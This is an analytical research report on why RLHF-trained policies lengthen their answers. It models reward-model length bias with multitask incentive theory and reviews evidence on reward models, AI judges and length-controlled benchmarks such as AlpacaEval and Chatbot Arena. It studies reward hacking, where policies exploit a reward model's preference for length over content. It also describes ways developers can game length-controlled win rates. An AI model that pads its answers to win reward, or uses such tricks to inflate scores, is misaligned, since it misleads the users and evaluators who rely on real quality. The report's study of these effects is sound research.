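The calculation below is original to this report. It starts from the exact solution to the training problem given earlier, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also uses. As in that paper, β replaces λ as the symbol for the weight on the KL penalty.

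Suppose that a few numerical features, such as length and the quality of the content, describe each answer to a prompt. Under the reference policy these features follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights r. The solution multiplies the reference policy's density by exp(R/β), which gives another normal density with the same covariance and a different mean. Training therefore shifts the average features by

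Δ = Σr/β

at a KL cost of

KL = ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The same shift Δ maximises r·Δ − (β/2)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. This is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent solves when her cost is quadratic. The weights r correspond to the pay for each task, and the reference policy corresponds to the work she would do without a bonus.

The matrix Σ also determines exactly how easily training can change a feature. A reward of 1 per unit of a feature shifts that feature by its variance divided by β. If the reference policy's answers vary a lot in length, a small reward for length will change their average length considerably.

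For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the cross-derivative of the cost is

C₁₂ = −βρ/(1 − ρ²).

If the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, length and quality are complements, and making long answers more probable will also raise average quality. They are substitutes if the longer answers tend to be worse.

Now let β = 1, and let the reward model give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 3. Quality then rises by 1 + 3ρ. If length had no weight, quality would rise by 1 whatever the correlation ρ.

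| Correlation | Quality gain, length rewarded | KL used | Quality gain, length unrewarded, β = 1 | Quality gain, length unrewarded, same KL as in column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 1 | 2.86 |

With β fixed, rewarding length improves quality when the correlation is positive, makes no difference when it is zero, and almost eliminates the quality gain from training when it is −0.3. If the correlation were below −1/3, training would lower quality.

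The last column shows how much quality rises if the developer removes length from the reward and lets the policy move as far as before. Quality rises more in every row, even where length and quality are complements. At zero correlation, for example, it rises by 3.16 instead of 1, because the policy can use the entire KL of 5 to improve quality.

Diversion therefore requires either a negative correlation or a binding budget. Without either, the policy's answers get longer but their quality is no worse than it would have been, which is ordinary proxy gaming.

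The middle row resembles what Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. Total reward rises by 10, with 9 from length and 1 from quality. But at the same β, quality would also have risen by 1 if length had not been rewarded.

### Does the budget bind in practice?

In best-of-n selection, rewarding length reduces the gain in quality. The standard formula for the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues use, is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among eight answers gives a divergence of about 1.2 whatever the reward contains. With zero correlation and the weights above, the chosen answer would be 0.45 better than average in quality, compared with 1.42 if the reward covered quality alone. The system can keep only one answer, so choosing one for its length may mean discarding a better one.

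GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect. Adding a reward for length increases this standard deviation, which shrinks the effective weight on everything else. In the example, with large groups and zero correlation, the weight on quality and the gain in quality both fall from 1 to 0.32, while KL is 0.5 with or without the length reward. So in this simple setting, the division makes a KL penalty act like a fixed limit on KL.

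PPO with a fixed β and enough steps to reach the optimum would have no such limit if its rewards aren't rescaled in this way. Stopping early or limiting the total KL would bring the limit back. Whether added length lowers quality may therefore depend on a detail of the optimiser that is unrelated to the reward model.

Researchers can roughly estimate the correlation from the experiment in which Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers. In the normal model, that choice should raise quality by about 1.42ρ. If the judges had measured quality perfectly, the win rates would imply correlations of about 0.18 on Stack Exchange, −0.05 on WebGPT and 0.05 on the dialogues. The judges were imperfect, so these numbers could be off in either direction. But they give no sign that length and quality were strong substitutes in that model, so a binding budget would be the more likely route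 to diversion.

The normal model also has limits. In it, quality never falls as training continues if the direction of change is fixed and the correlation is zero or more, but the gold scores of Gao and colleagues did fall. Real answers also have a maximum length, and a reward model's score may not be a weighted sum. The example is most reliable for small changes to the policy, before extremal effects set in.

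### Five tests

The example suggests five findings that would support the diversion account. Some would be much weaker evidence than others, because ordinary proxy gaming could produce them too.

| Finding | Does proxy gaming alone predict it? |
|---|---|
| At equal KL, policies that lengthen their answers more improve the content less | Only where length uses up KL that the policy would otherwise have spent on content |
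| Content improves more when length earns no reward | No, although it does predict less padding |
| After length loses its reward, another cheap feature grows, and researchers named it in advance | It allows for other flaws, but gives no reason for them to grow |
| A higher cost of length shortens answers and improves content | The shortening, but not the improvement |
| Better measurement of content improves it and also shortens answers, with the reward for length unchanged | The improvement, but not the shortening |

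Displacement at equal KL is the easiest finding to obtain and to overrate. In the example, it appears at every correlation short of a perfect one, since moving towards longer answers always uses some KL. This matters if training really does limit KL. Otherwise, the comparison is with a policy that nobody would have trained. A loss of quality at equal β would be more convincing, because it would mean that length and quality are substitutes in the exact sense of the multitask model.

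For the same reason, an experiment that removes length from the reward should report both comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can still produce different policies. Removing length changes the scale of the reward, and the new policy may stay closer to the reference policy only because moving away from it raises the reward less.

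This second test has two other complications. Judges who dislike padding will prefer the new answers even if the content hasn't changed, so the test has to measure content separately, for instance by counting factual errors. A new reward model trained to ignore length may also be better at recognising good content. If so, the improvement would come from better information, not from any effort that had gone into length. The cleanest design would leave the content part of the reward unchanged.

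To test whether another feature takes over, a researcher has to predict which one before training. Almost any reward model has several flaws, and a researcher who checks enough features afterward will probably find one that grew. Suppose the reward model in the example also gives a weight of 2 to a confident tone, uncorrelated with both length and quality. Confidence rises by 2 while length is rewarded. If length loses its reward and β stays the same, confidence still rises by 2. If KL is instead held at its old value of 7, confidence rises by 3.35. Proxy gaming without a budget explains the rise of 2, but only competition for KL explains the additional 1.35.

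A correlation could also cause such a shift. If confident answers tend to be short, a reward for length also suppresses confidence, so removing that reward will increase confidence even at the same β. In both cases, a researcher can calculate the expected change from the reward weights and the reference policy's answers before training starts. Lamparth and colleagues call the broader phenomenon reward bias substitution.

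The fourth test changes how much KL divergence it takes to lengthen answers. A developer could do this by starting from a reference policy whose answers vary less in length. A fixed penalty for each token, the most common way to discourage long answers, instead changes the reward by reducing the weight on length. Suppose the new reference policy halves the standard deviation of length in the example and leaves the correlation at zero. At β = 1, length then rises by 0.75 instead of 3, while quality still rises by 1. If the KL budget is fixed at 5 instead, quality rises by 1.75. Shorter answers would be expected on any account in which policies exploit whatever is easy, so the evidence for diversion has to come from the content.

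The last test is to measure content more accurately. If the weight on quality goes from 1 to 3 and the budget is again 5, quality rises by 2.24 instead of 1, and length rises by 2.24 instead of 3, even though the reward for length hasn't changed. With β fixed at 1 and zero correlation, length would still rise by 3. Experiments rarely isolate this effect. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data led to better gold scores, which we would expect under either account. A better reward model may also give less credit for length, which would be enough to explain shorter answers.

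### What a confirmed case looks like

An experiment in Chinese factories shows what evidence of diversion can look like in human workers. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packaging at five firms in Fujian province that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded each worker's output, but inspected no more than 5% of the goods and didn't trace faulty items to the workers who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

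After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid a piece rate for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. In the other round, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output rose about 26% above the baseline with the bonus and 9% with the letter. The defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that workers actually made, averaged 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. In estimates that follow the same workers over time, the bonus raised the defect rate by about 72% compared with the letter. The direction of this effect is more certain than its exact size. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the recorded hours, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms, though they report that the size of that number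 made little difference.

In the same estimates, workers who received the letter produced more than at baseline without a significant increase in defects, which is evidence against the possibility that faster work always means worse work. Perhaps the much larger increase in speed under the bonus caused mistakes that a small increase did not, but even then the workers had chosen speed over care because they were paid extra only for speed.

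The effect also differed by pay system. For workers on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% compared with the letter, and defects increased clearly. For workers already paid a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, also reports a significant trade-off only for workers on fixed wages. The firms had chosen these pay systems themselves, so other differences between the factories could have contributed. But the pattern is plausible, since people who already earn more by working faster have less room to speed up.

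The losses were small in absolute terms. Output rose so much that the number of good units still increased, so a manager who counted only those would have been pleased with the bonus. This is still diversion, because the workers made more mistakes than they would have without the bonus.

Other studies of workers often find no such trade-off. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not lower quality on tasks whose quality managers could observe. This fits the theory's claim that better measurement protects the work a bonus leaves out, although the tasks were different. Hong and colleagues also cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the rewarded results without harming the others.

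An experiment on preference training could follow the same plan. It would be easier in one respect, because a developer can train two copies of the same model that differ only in the reward, whereas a worker can't undo the experience of the bonus round. The difficult part is replacing the inspectors with a judge of content who doesn't simply favour longer answers.

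## Is length cheap to produce and reliably rewarded?

The factory bonus changed behaviour because workers could speed up fairly easily and every extra unit earned them money. Multitask theory predicts a similar shift towards length only if longer answers earn more reward fairly consistently and the policy can easily produce them. There is much more evidence on whether length is rewarded than on how easily the policy can produce it.

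### Preference data and the reward models fitted to them

Singhal and colleagues measured the reward for length on the three datasets from their PPO experiments: WebGPT, the technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack) and the machine-written dialogues (RLCD).

For each dataset, they counted how often the preferred answer was also the longer one. They then trained a reward model on the data, scored eight sampled answers to each prompt, and correlated score with length within each group of eight. Comparing answers to the same prompt is important because training can change a policy's answers but not the prompts it receives.

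| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Mean tokens per answer | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| The same tilt as a correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The fourth row converts the labels' tilt toward longer answers into a correlation, so that it can be compared with the last row. If length and preference follow a joint normal distribution with correlation c, the longer answer wins a share ½ + arcsin(c)/π of the pairs, so 55.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. The comparison is rough, because the pairs in a dataset are not the answers that the model sampled. But the correlation is clearly higher for the reward model than for the labels, four times as high on WebGPT and less than twice as high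 on the other sets.

WebGPT's labels show the weakest preference for longer answers, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. That reward model is also the least accurate, only about six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

### How a weak tilt becomes a strong one

A simple example explains part of the increase. Suppose answers come in two lengths, judges choose the longer one 55.7% of the time, and nothing else about the answers affects their choice. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives long answers a reward log(0.557/0.443) ≈ 0.23 higher than short ones. This difference is small, but it is the only one the reward model has learned, so its scores correlate perfectly with length even though the labels are very noisy.

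Training the policy then magnifies the small difference, as in the earlier example of a small reward per token. With the same KL weight of 0.04, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

Real answers differ in many ways besides length, so a reward model could have learned to reward other features. To find out what their reward models had learned, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data. After each of the last four passes, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score for every training pair, then averaged the results for each pair. A large positive average means the model confidently ranks the two answers as labeled, and a large negative one means it confidently ranks them the other way.

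Most gaps were close to zero, so the models had barely learned to tell the answers in those pairs apart. The preferred answer was usually longer in pairs with large positive gaps and usually shorter in pairs with large negative gaps. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

The confident errors are the most informative part of this result. If length merely accompanied good content in the easy pairs, we would expect the models to be less confident in the longer answer when the label favoured the shorter one. Some of those labels could be mistakes, but reliance on length is a simpler explanation. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy, length-biased pairs may dominate training. The pattern remained when they trained without the pairs in the middle of the distribution.

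Other researchers have also found reward models that barely distinguish many of their pairs. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, studied Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They asked GPT-4 to grade how much better each preferred answer was, from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior", and the grades were well spread out. On the same kind of data, the reward models' score gaps between preferred and rejected answers clustered around zero. This suggests that the models were missing real differences in quality, at least as judged by GPT-4. Accuracy was only slightly higher with a larger model, at 72.0% with 13 billion parameters compared with 71.7% with 7 billion. Singhal and colleagues also report only a small improvement from a 13-billion-parameter model.

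### Noise and the weights of the contract

Human labels are noisy. Qin and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A network trained on such labels may also be poor at detecting an answer's quality, but it can easily detect its length.

Let judges care only about quality q, and let length l have correlation ρ with it. Both have mean zero and variance 1. The network reads length exactly but gets only a noisy reading of quality, q̂ = q + e, where the error e has variance s². If all the variables are normal and the error is independent, the best estimate of quality is

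K·q̂ + ρ(1 − K)·l, with K = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + s²).

A reward model fitted to many comparisons would learn something roughly proportional to this. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.3.

| Noise s² | Weight on quality reading | Weight on length | Score's correlation with length | Score's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
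| 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

So length can get a large weight in the score even if no judge cares about it. That weight is a good use of the evidence as long as the answers come from a source that isn't optimizing the score. It becomes a problem when a policy is trained to maximize the score, as in the example of causal Goodhart.

The result is almost the opposite of what Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. In their model, a principal who can't measure quality well should weaken the incentive on quantity if the two are substitutes. Here, the less accurately the network measures quality, the more weight fitting puts on length. Nobody at the developer chooses this weighting. It arises because the procedure fits the labels without accounting for how a policy will respond to the weights.

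The three datasets fit this account only loosely. WebGPT, where the reward model was least accurate, has the highest correlation with length, but RLCD, where it was most accurate, still has a correlation of 0.67. This may be because RLCD's labels favor longer answers most strongly.

Reward can also decrease with length. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on harmlessness labels, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO against that model did not lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, so these labels would not favour long replies.

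### Reward models since 2023

More recent reward models seem to reward length less. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model and scored them with five reward models, four of them recent. Across the five, the average within-prompt correlation between score and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 on AlpacaEval and from −0.02 to 0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The oldest model had the highest correlation on both sets.

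These numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.55 to 0.72 above, because the prompts and the model that wrote the answers were different. But they do show that the correlation depends on how it is measured. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the AlpacaEval answers across prompts, it averaged 0.32 in absolute size, compared with 0.10 within prompts. Prompts that call for longer answers may also tend to get higher scores, and a policy can't exploit that.

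Answers have grown by very different amounts in training runs with recent reward models. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO against one of the five, whose correlation on AlpacaEval was 0.13, and average length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. But they capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, answers at least doubled in length. A weak correlation among ordinary answers may be a poor guide to what happens after long training, or the reward models may differ.

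Process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, also have a length bias. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on correcting this bias, compared steps from mathematical solutions with longer versions that used the same logic. The same reward model consistently scored the longer versions higher. Better reasoning can't explain the difference, because the content hadn't changed.

But this doesn't hold for every model that grades reasoning. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini under-rated steps of more than 200 characters by about 30 percentage points, and shorter ones by 7 to 10. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, where its ratings were harsher anyway, so length may not be the whole cause.

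### Do judges want length or information?

A preference for longer answers could be a preference for what the extra words contain. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but leaves open whether a reward model's scores should have zero correlation with length, because people often favour detailed answers.

Overall, people favor longer answers only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Findeis and colleagues in which a language model applied the principle of preferring the longer answer. The model's choices matched 57.1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in another dataset, PRISM. These figures are close to WebGPT's. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a consistent but modest tilt toward longer answers in human preference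 data.

The preference for longer answers may reverse when the difference in length is extreme. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that human and GPT annotators tended to choose the longer answer when the gap was moderate, but humans tended to choose the shorter one when the gap was very large. None of these preferences was strong. Still, a reward model trained mostly on moderate gaps could keep favoring longer answers even at lengths that people dislike.

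These studies can't separate length from information, because they only observe which answers people chose. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the lengths in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the best documents and generated new versions of the weaker ones, which were now longer than the best documents by about as much as the originals had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs.

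The best document's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the effects of length and the remaining differences add up, about two thirds of its original advantage over an even split was associated with length. Yang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a bias towards length as such. The model had written new documents instead of padding the old ones, so the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

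The lawyers seem to have used length as a rough sign of thoroughness. In the original comparisons, the better document won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in words and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If the content of each additional paragraph had persuaded them, we might expect a steeper rise, although the pairs also differed in quality.

AI judges' ratings of medical answers are strongly associated with length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the same judge's ratings of answers to the same question, adjusting for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. On a set of simulated conversations, the improvement in rank was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. Here too, the longer answers may have been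 better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, at least in clinical comparisons. Winning answers there were systematically longer, but preference was associated with worse scores on safety-critical criteria.

Not all AI judges favour length. *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian-language judges, found that one model picked the longer answer in up to 57% of comparisons, depending on the type of error, while two others did so less than 40% of the time. A developer's choice of judge can therefore greatly affect how often longer answers win, though these rates don't measure how often the longer answer deserved to win.

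On tasks with images, AI judges seem to favour more informative answers even when they are wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which the more informative one was the wrong choice 32% of the time. The judges chose correctly in more than 65% of all pairs. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data, so the judges tested may have relied on little besides informativeness.

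Some of the reward for length is probably a reward for information. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hu and colleagues in which scores rose with length when the added words carried real content. Lamparth and colleagues also describe training with rubrics in which criteria that required something to be present accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Under such a rubric, adding material is the obvious way to gain points, and there is little risk in including too much.

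### What does a longer answer cost?

The claim that longer answers are easy to produce is common, but direct evidence for it is harder to find. Wang and colleagues, for example, make the claim without measuring the difficulty. A direct test would move copies of one policy towards longer answers and towards more accurate ones, and record how much KL divergence or training each change took. Singhal and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but their results allow a rough estimate.

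Choosing the longest of eight answers raised the average length from 100 to 141 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 249 on Stack and from 59 to 117 on RLCD. By the formula for best-of-n selection, this corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats from the original model, which was enough to nearly double the length of answers on the RLCD dialogues.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a policy that keeps only its correct answers has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the original model. Going from being right 30% of the time to being right every time therefore takes a KL divergence of about 1.2. So improving accuracy, like adding length, seems to require little KL divergence, provided that the reward can identify the correct answers.

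That proviso makes a large difference in practice. In the GSM8K experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, five reward models each chose from the same 64 answers to each problem, so every selection moved the same distance from the reference policy, a KL divergence of about 3.2. The chosen answers were correct 32.8% of the time with the worst reward model, whose scores also correlated most strongly with length, and 71.9% of the time with the best.

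The normal model from the previous section gives the same answer in general form. Training shifts each feature, measured in standard deviations, by

(correlation of the feature with the score) × √(2·KL).

Moving length alone by one standard deviation is exactly as hard as moving quality alone by the same amount. In the noisiest row of the table above, length moves further than quality, 0.72 to 0.42, because the score tracks length better. If the reward model measured quality perfectly, the ratio would be 0.30 to 1. On this measure, length appears easier to move than quality largely because of the reward model.

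Length is probably easier for the policy itself to learn than correctness in two situations. The first is when the question is hard. A model that finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts would need a KL divergence of 6.9 to give it every time, and in ordinary training it might never produce a correct answer to learn from. By contrast, its answers to almost any prompt vary in length.

The other is a change that has to work across many prompts. A policy can write more by becoming less likely to stop. Suppose the reference policy ends its answer after each sentence with probability 0.2, so that answers average five sentences. Lowering this to 0.1 doubles the average, with a KL divergence of only 0.37 if the sentences are otherwise unchanged. The same adjustment works for every question, whereas correcting factual errors usually requires a different change for each one. This would make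 length easier to learn from limited training, although the example doesn't show how large the advantage is.

In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, 150 to 200 PPO steps were enough to produce the longer answers, and runs of up to 400 steps brought no general improvement in reward or simulated preferences. So training a model to write longer answers doesn't take long, but without a matching run that rewards accuracy alone, we can't say whether accuracy would have taken longer to improve.

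Length also becomes harder to add as answers move beyond the reference policy's usual range. The longest-of-eight results imply that answers to the same WebGPT prompt had a standard deviation in length of about 29 tokens. If lengths are normally distributed, PPO's increase of 130 tokens would need a KL divergence of about 10, compared with 1.2 for the first 41 tokens. The normal curve is unreliable that far from the average, but the increase in divergence per added token is consistent with the convex cost function that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume.

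## How can quality be measured apart from length?

The factory experiment worked because inspectors could count defects. Open-ended answers rarely have anything so easy to count, so developers usually ask a language model to compare them, and many such judges favour the longer answer. One remedy is to correct the judge's comparisons statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, one of the collections of chat prompts described earlier.

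### From a raw to a controlled win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its designers chose to resemble what people asked in the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The model being tested and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100.

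The correction has two steps. First, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ·tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

Here d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d. The θ terms measure the general gap between the two models, and φ measures how much the judge's preference rises with length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, where γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x.

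The second step sets d to zero for every instruction and averages the predictions that remain:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

This estimates how often m would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose that θₘ = θ_b, φ is 0.8, and m's answers are always one standard deviation longer. If we ignore instruction difficulty, the raw win rate would be about 65% and the controlled rate 50%.

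The tanh function flattens as the difference grows. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and almost 1 at three, so a very long answer gets hardly more credit than a long one. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. It also preserves two useful properties of a win rate: a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 70% into 30%. Most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

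Each model has its own φ, which the regression estimates separately so that a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. The estimate therefore comes from comparing a model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones. If all its answers are far longer than the baseline's, tanh(d/s) is close to 1 for all of them, and the data can't show how much of the model's success is due to length. The regression's mild penalty on large values of φ would then leave much of the advantage in θₘ, where the correction doesn't remove it.

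The penalty is meant to stop developers from gaming the length-controlled win rate. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute the many losses to shortness and predict that the model would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, while the controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the trick still works to some extent.

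### What the correction achieves

Dubois and colleagues tested the measure by telling six models either to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each model's win rate, in per cent, changed between the concise and the verbose instruction.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → verbose | Gap in points | Controlled win rate, concise → verbose | Gap in points |
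|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 → 6.8 | 2.3 |

The correction shrinks the gap between the concise and verbose versions from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost eliminates it for Mixtral. But the gap for the June version of GPT-4 only falls from 14 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 and Alpaca it gets slightly wider. Points slightly understate the correction's effect on these models, because their controlled rates are higher to begin with. The verbose instruction multiplies the June GPT-4's odds of winning by 2.9 on the raw measure and by 1.9 on the controlled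 one, so a developer could still gain a good deal by changing one line of the prompt.

The remaining movement may not be an error. Without an instruction to be concise or verbose, the June GPT-4 has a length-controlled win rate of 30.2%. The rate falls 8.6 points when the model is told to be concise and rises only 3.6 when it is told to be verbose. The concise answers may have left out something useful, in which case even a perfect measure of quality should fall. The win rates are also compatible with the correction removing too little of the judge's preference for length.

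The method's other main success is closer agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the bootstrap p-value of 0.07 falls a little short of the usual standard for significance. The Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, however, and its voters also tend to favour longer answers. The closer agreement therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge's preference for length had distorted the ranking more than the voters' preference did. It can't show that the controlled rate measures quality apart from length, because the Arena ranking doesn't either.

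Dubois and colleagues also compared their regression method with two simpler ones. The first averages a model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer with its win rate where its answer was shorter. This had a correlation of 0.95 with the Arena, and the truncation trick added 41 points to a model's score. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Its correlation was 0.96, and truncation added 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but it was more sensitive than the regression to verbose and concise prompts.

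### Useful content that needs space

The regression treats length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of model indirectly affects the judge's verdict. The choice of model also affects the verdict directly, through the quality of the answer. The controlled win rate is meant to keep only the direct effect.

Controlling for length with a regression makes sense if length influences only the judge, but content influences both length and the verdict. Suppose a judge ignores length and counts only useful points, and each additional point takes 40 words and adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. A model that makes two more useful points than the baseline will write 80 more words and win 73% of the time. If the number of extra points varies across instructions, length will predict the verdicts as well as the number of points does. A regression that includes length but not the number of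 points could then attribute the entire advantage to length and give a controlled win rate of 50%.

Using a separate φ for each model makes this worse. If a model's longer answers are better than its shorter ones, the judge will prefer them, so φ will be large and the correction severe. A model that pads its answers with empty phrases that don't sway the judge will have a small φ and lose little. So among models with equally long answers, the correction may most penalize the one that uses the extra length best.

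Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes we want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That is reasonable for many questions, but for a request such as a legal analysis, it may mean judging the answer as if some of its content were missing.

### Stating the length in advance

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right length is often undefined. A good answer to a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could be a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and where they will read it. If the request leaves out those details, no statistical correction can supply them.

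The paper also shows that the controlled win rate still depends on length. For a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits, changing only the limits moved this rate between 23% and 29%. That is about the difference on this benchmark between the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 22.9%, and Mistral Medium, at 28.6%. A developer could therefore raise a model's controlled ranking by searching for the best length, without making the model more capable.

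One way to measure quality apart from length is to put a word limit in the prompt. A test built on 802 AlpacaEval instructions does this. For each instruction, the shortest answer from three strong models is the baseline, and its length is the limit. An answer over the limit loses automatically. A judge compares the others with the baseline, without seeing the limit.

Disqualifying answers that exceed a length limit removes the incentive to write at great length, but the score then partly measures whether models follow the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of instructions and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Since answers over the limit can't win, GPT-4 Turbo must have won about 58% of comparisons when it complied, and Llama about 43%. The two models complied on different instructions, so these rates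 aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Llama's lead came from following the limit and not from better content. The judge may also still favour the longer of two compliant answers.

### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena began to correct for length a few months after AlpacaEval did. LMSYS, the group then running the site, announced the method in *Does style matter?* in August 2024, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The Arena had been using the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into ratings. The new method, called style control, adds terms to this model for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

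The length correction measures the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. All models share one coefficient for length, so a model doesn't get a larger correction just because its own long answers are good. However, the correction penalizes useful words and padding equally.

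Length was by far the most important of these features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first on hard prompts. But Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for instance, can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate these effects.

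Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* to include the number of emojis and the positive or negative tone of an answer, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. They also warn that a positive tone may go together with real quality. Voters' style preferences don't seem to be fading, since LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time.

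Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that asks people to compare answers during their ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

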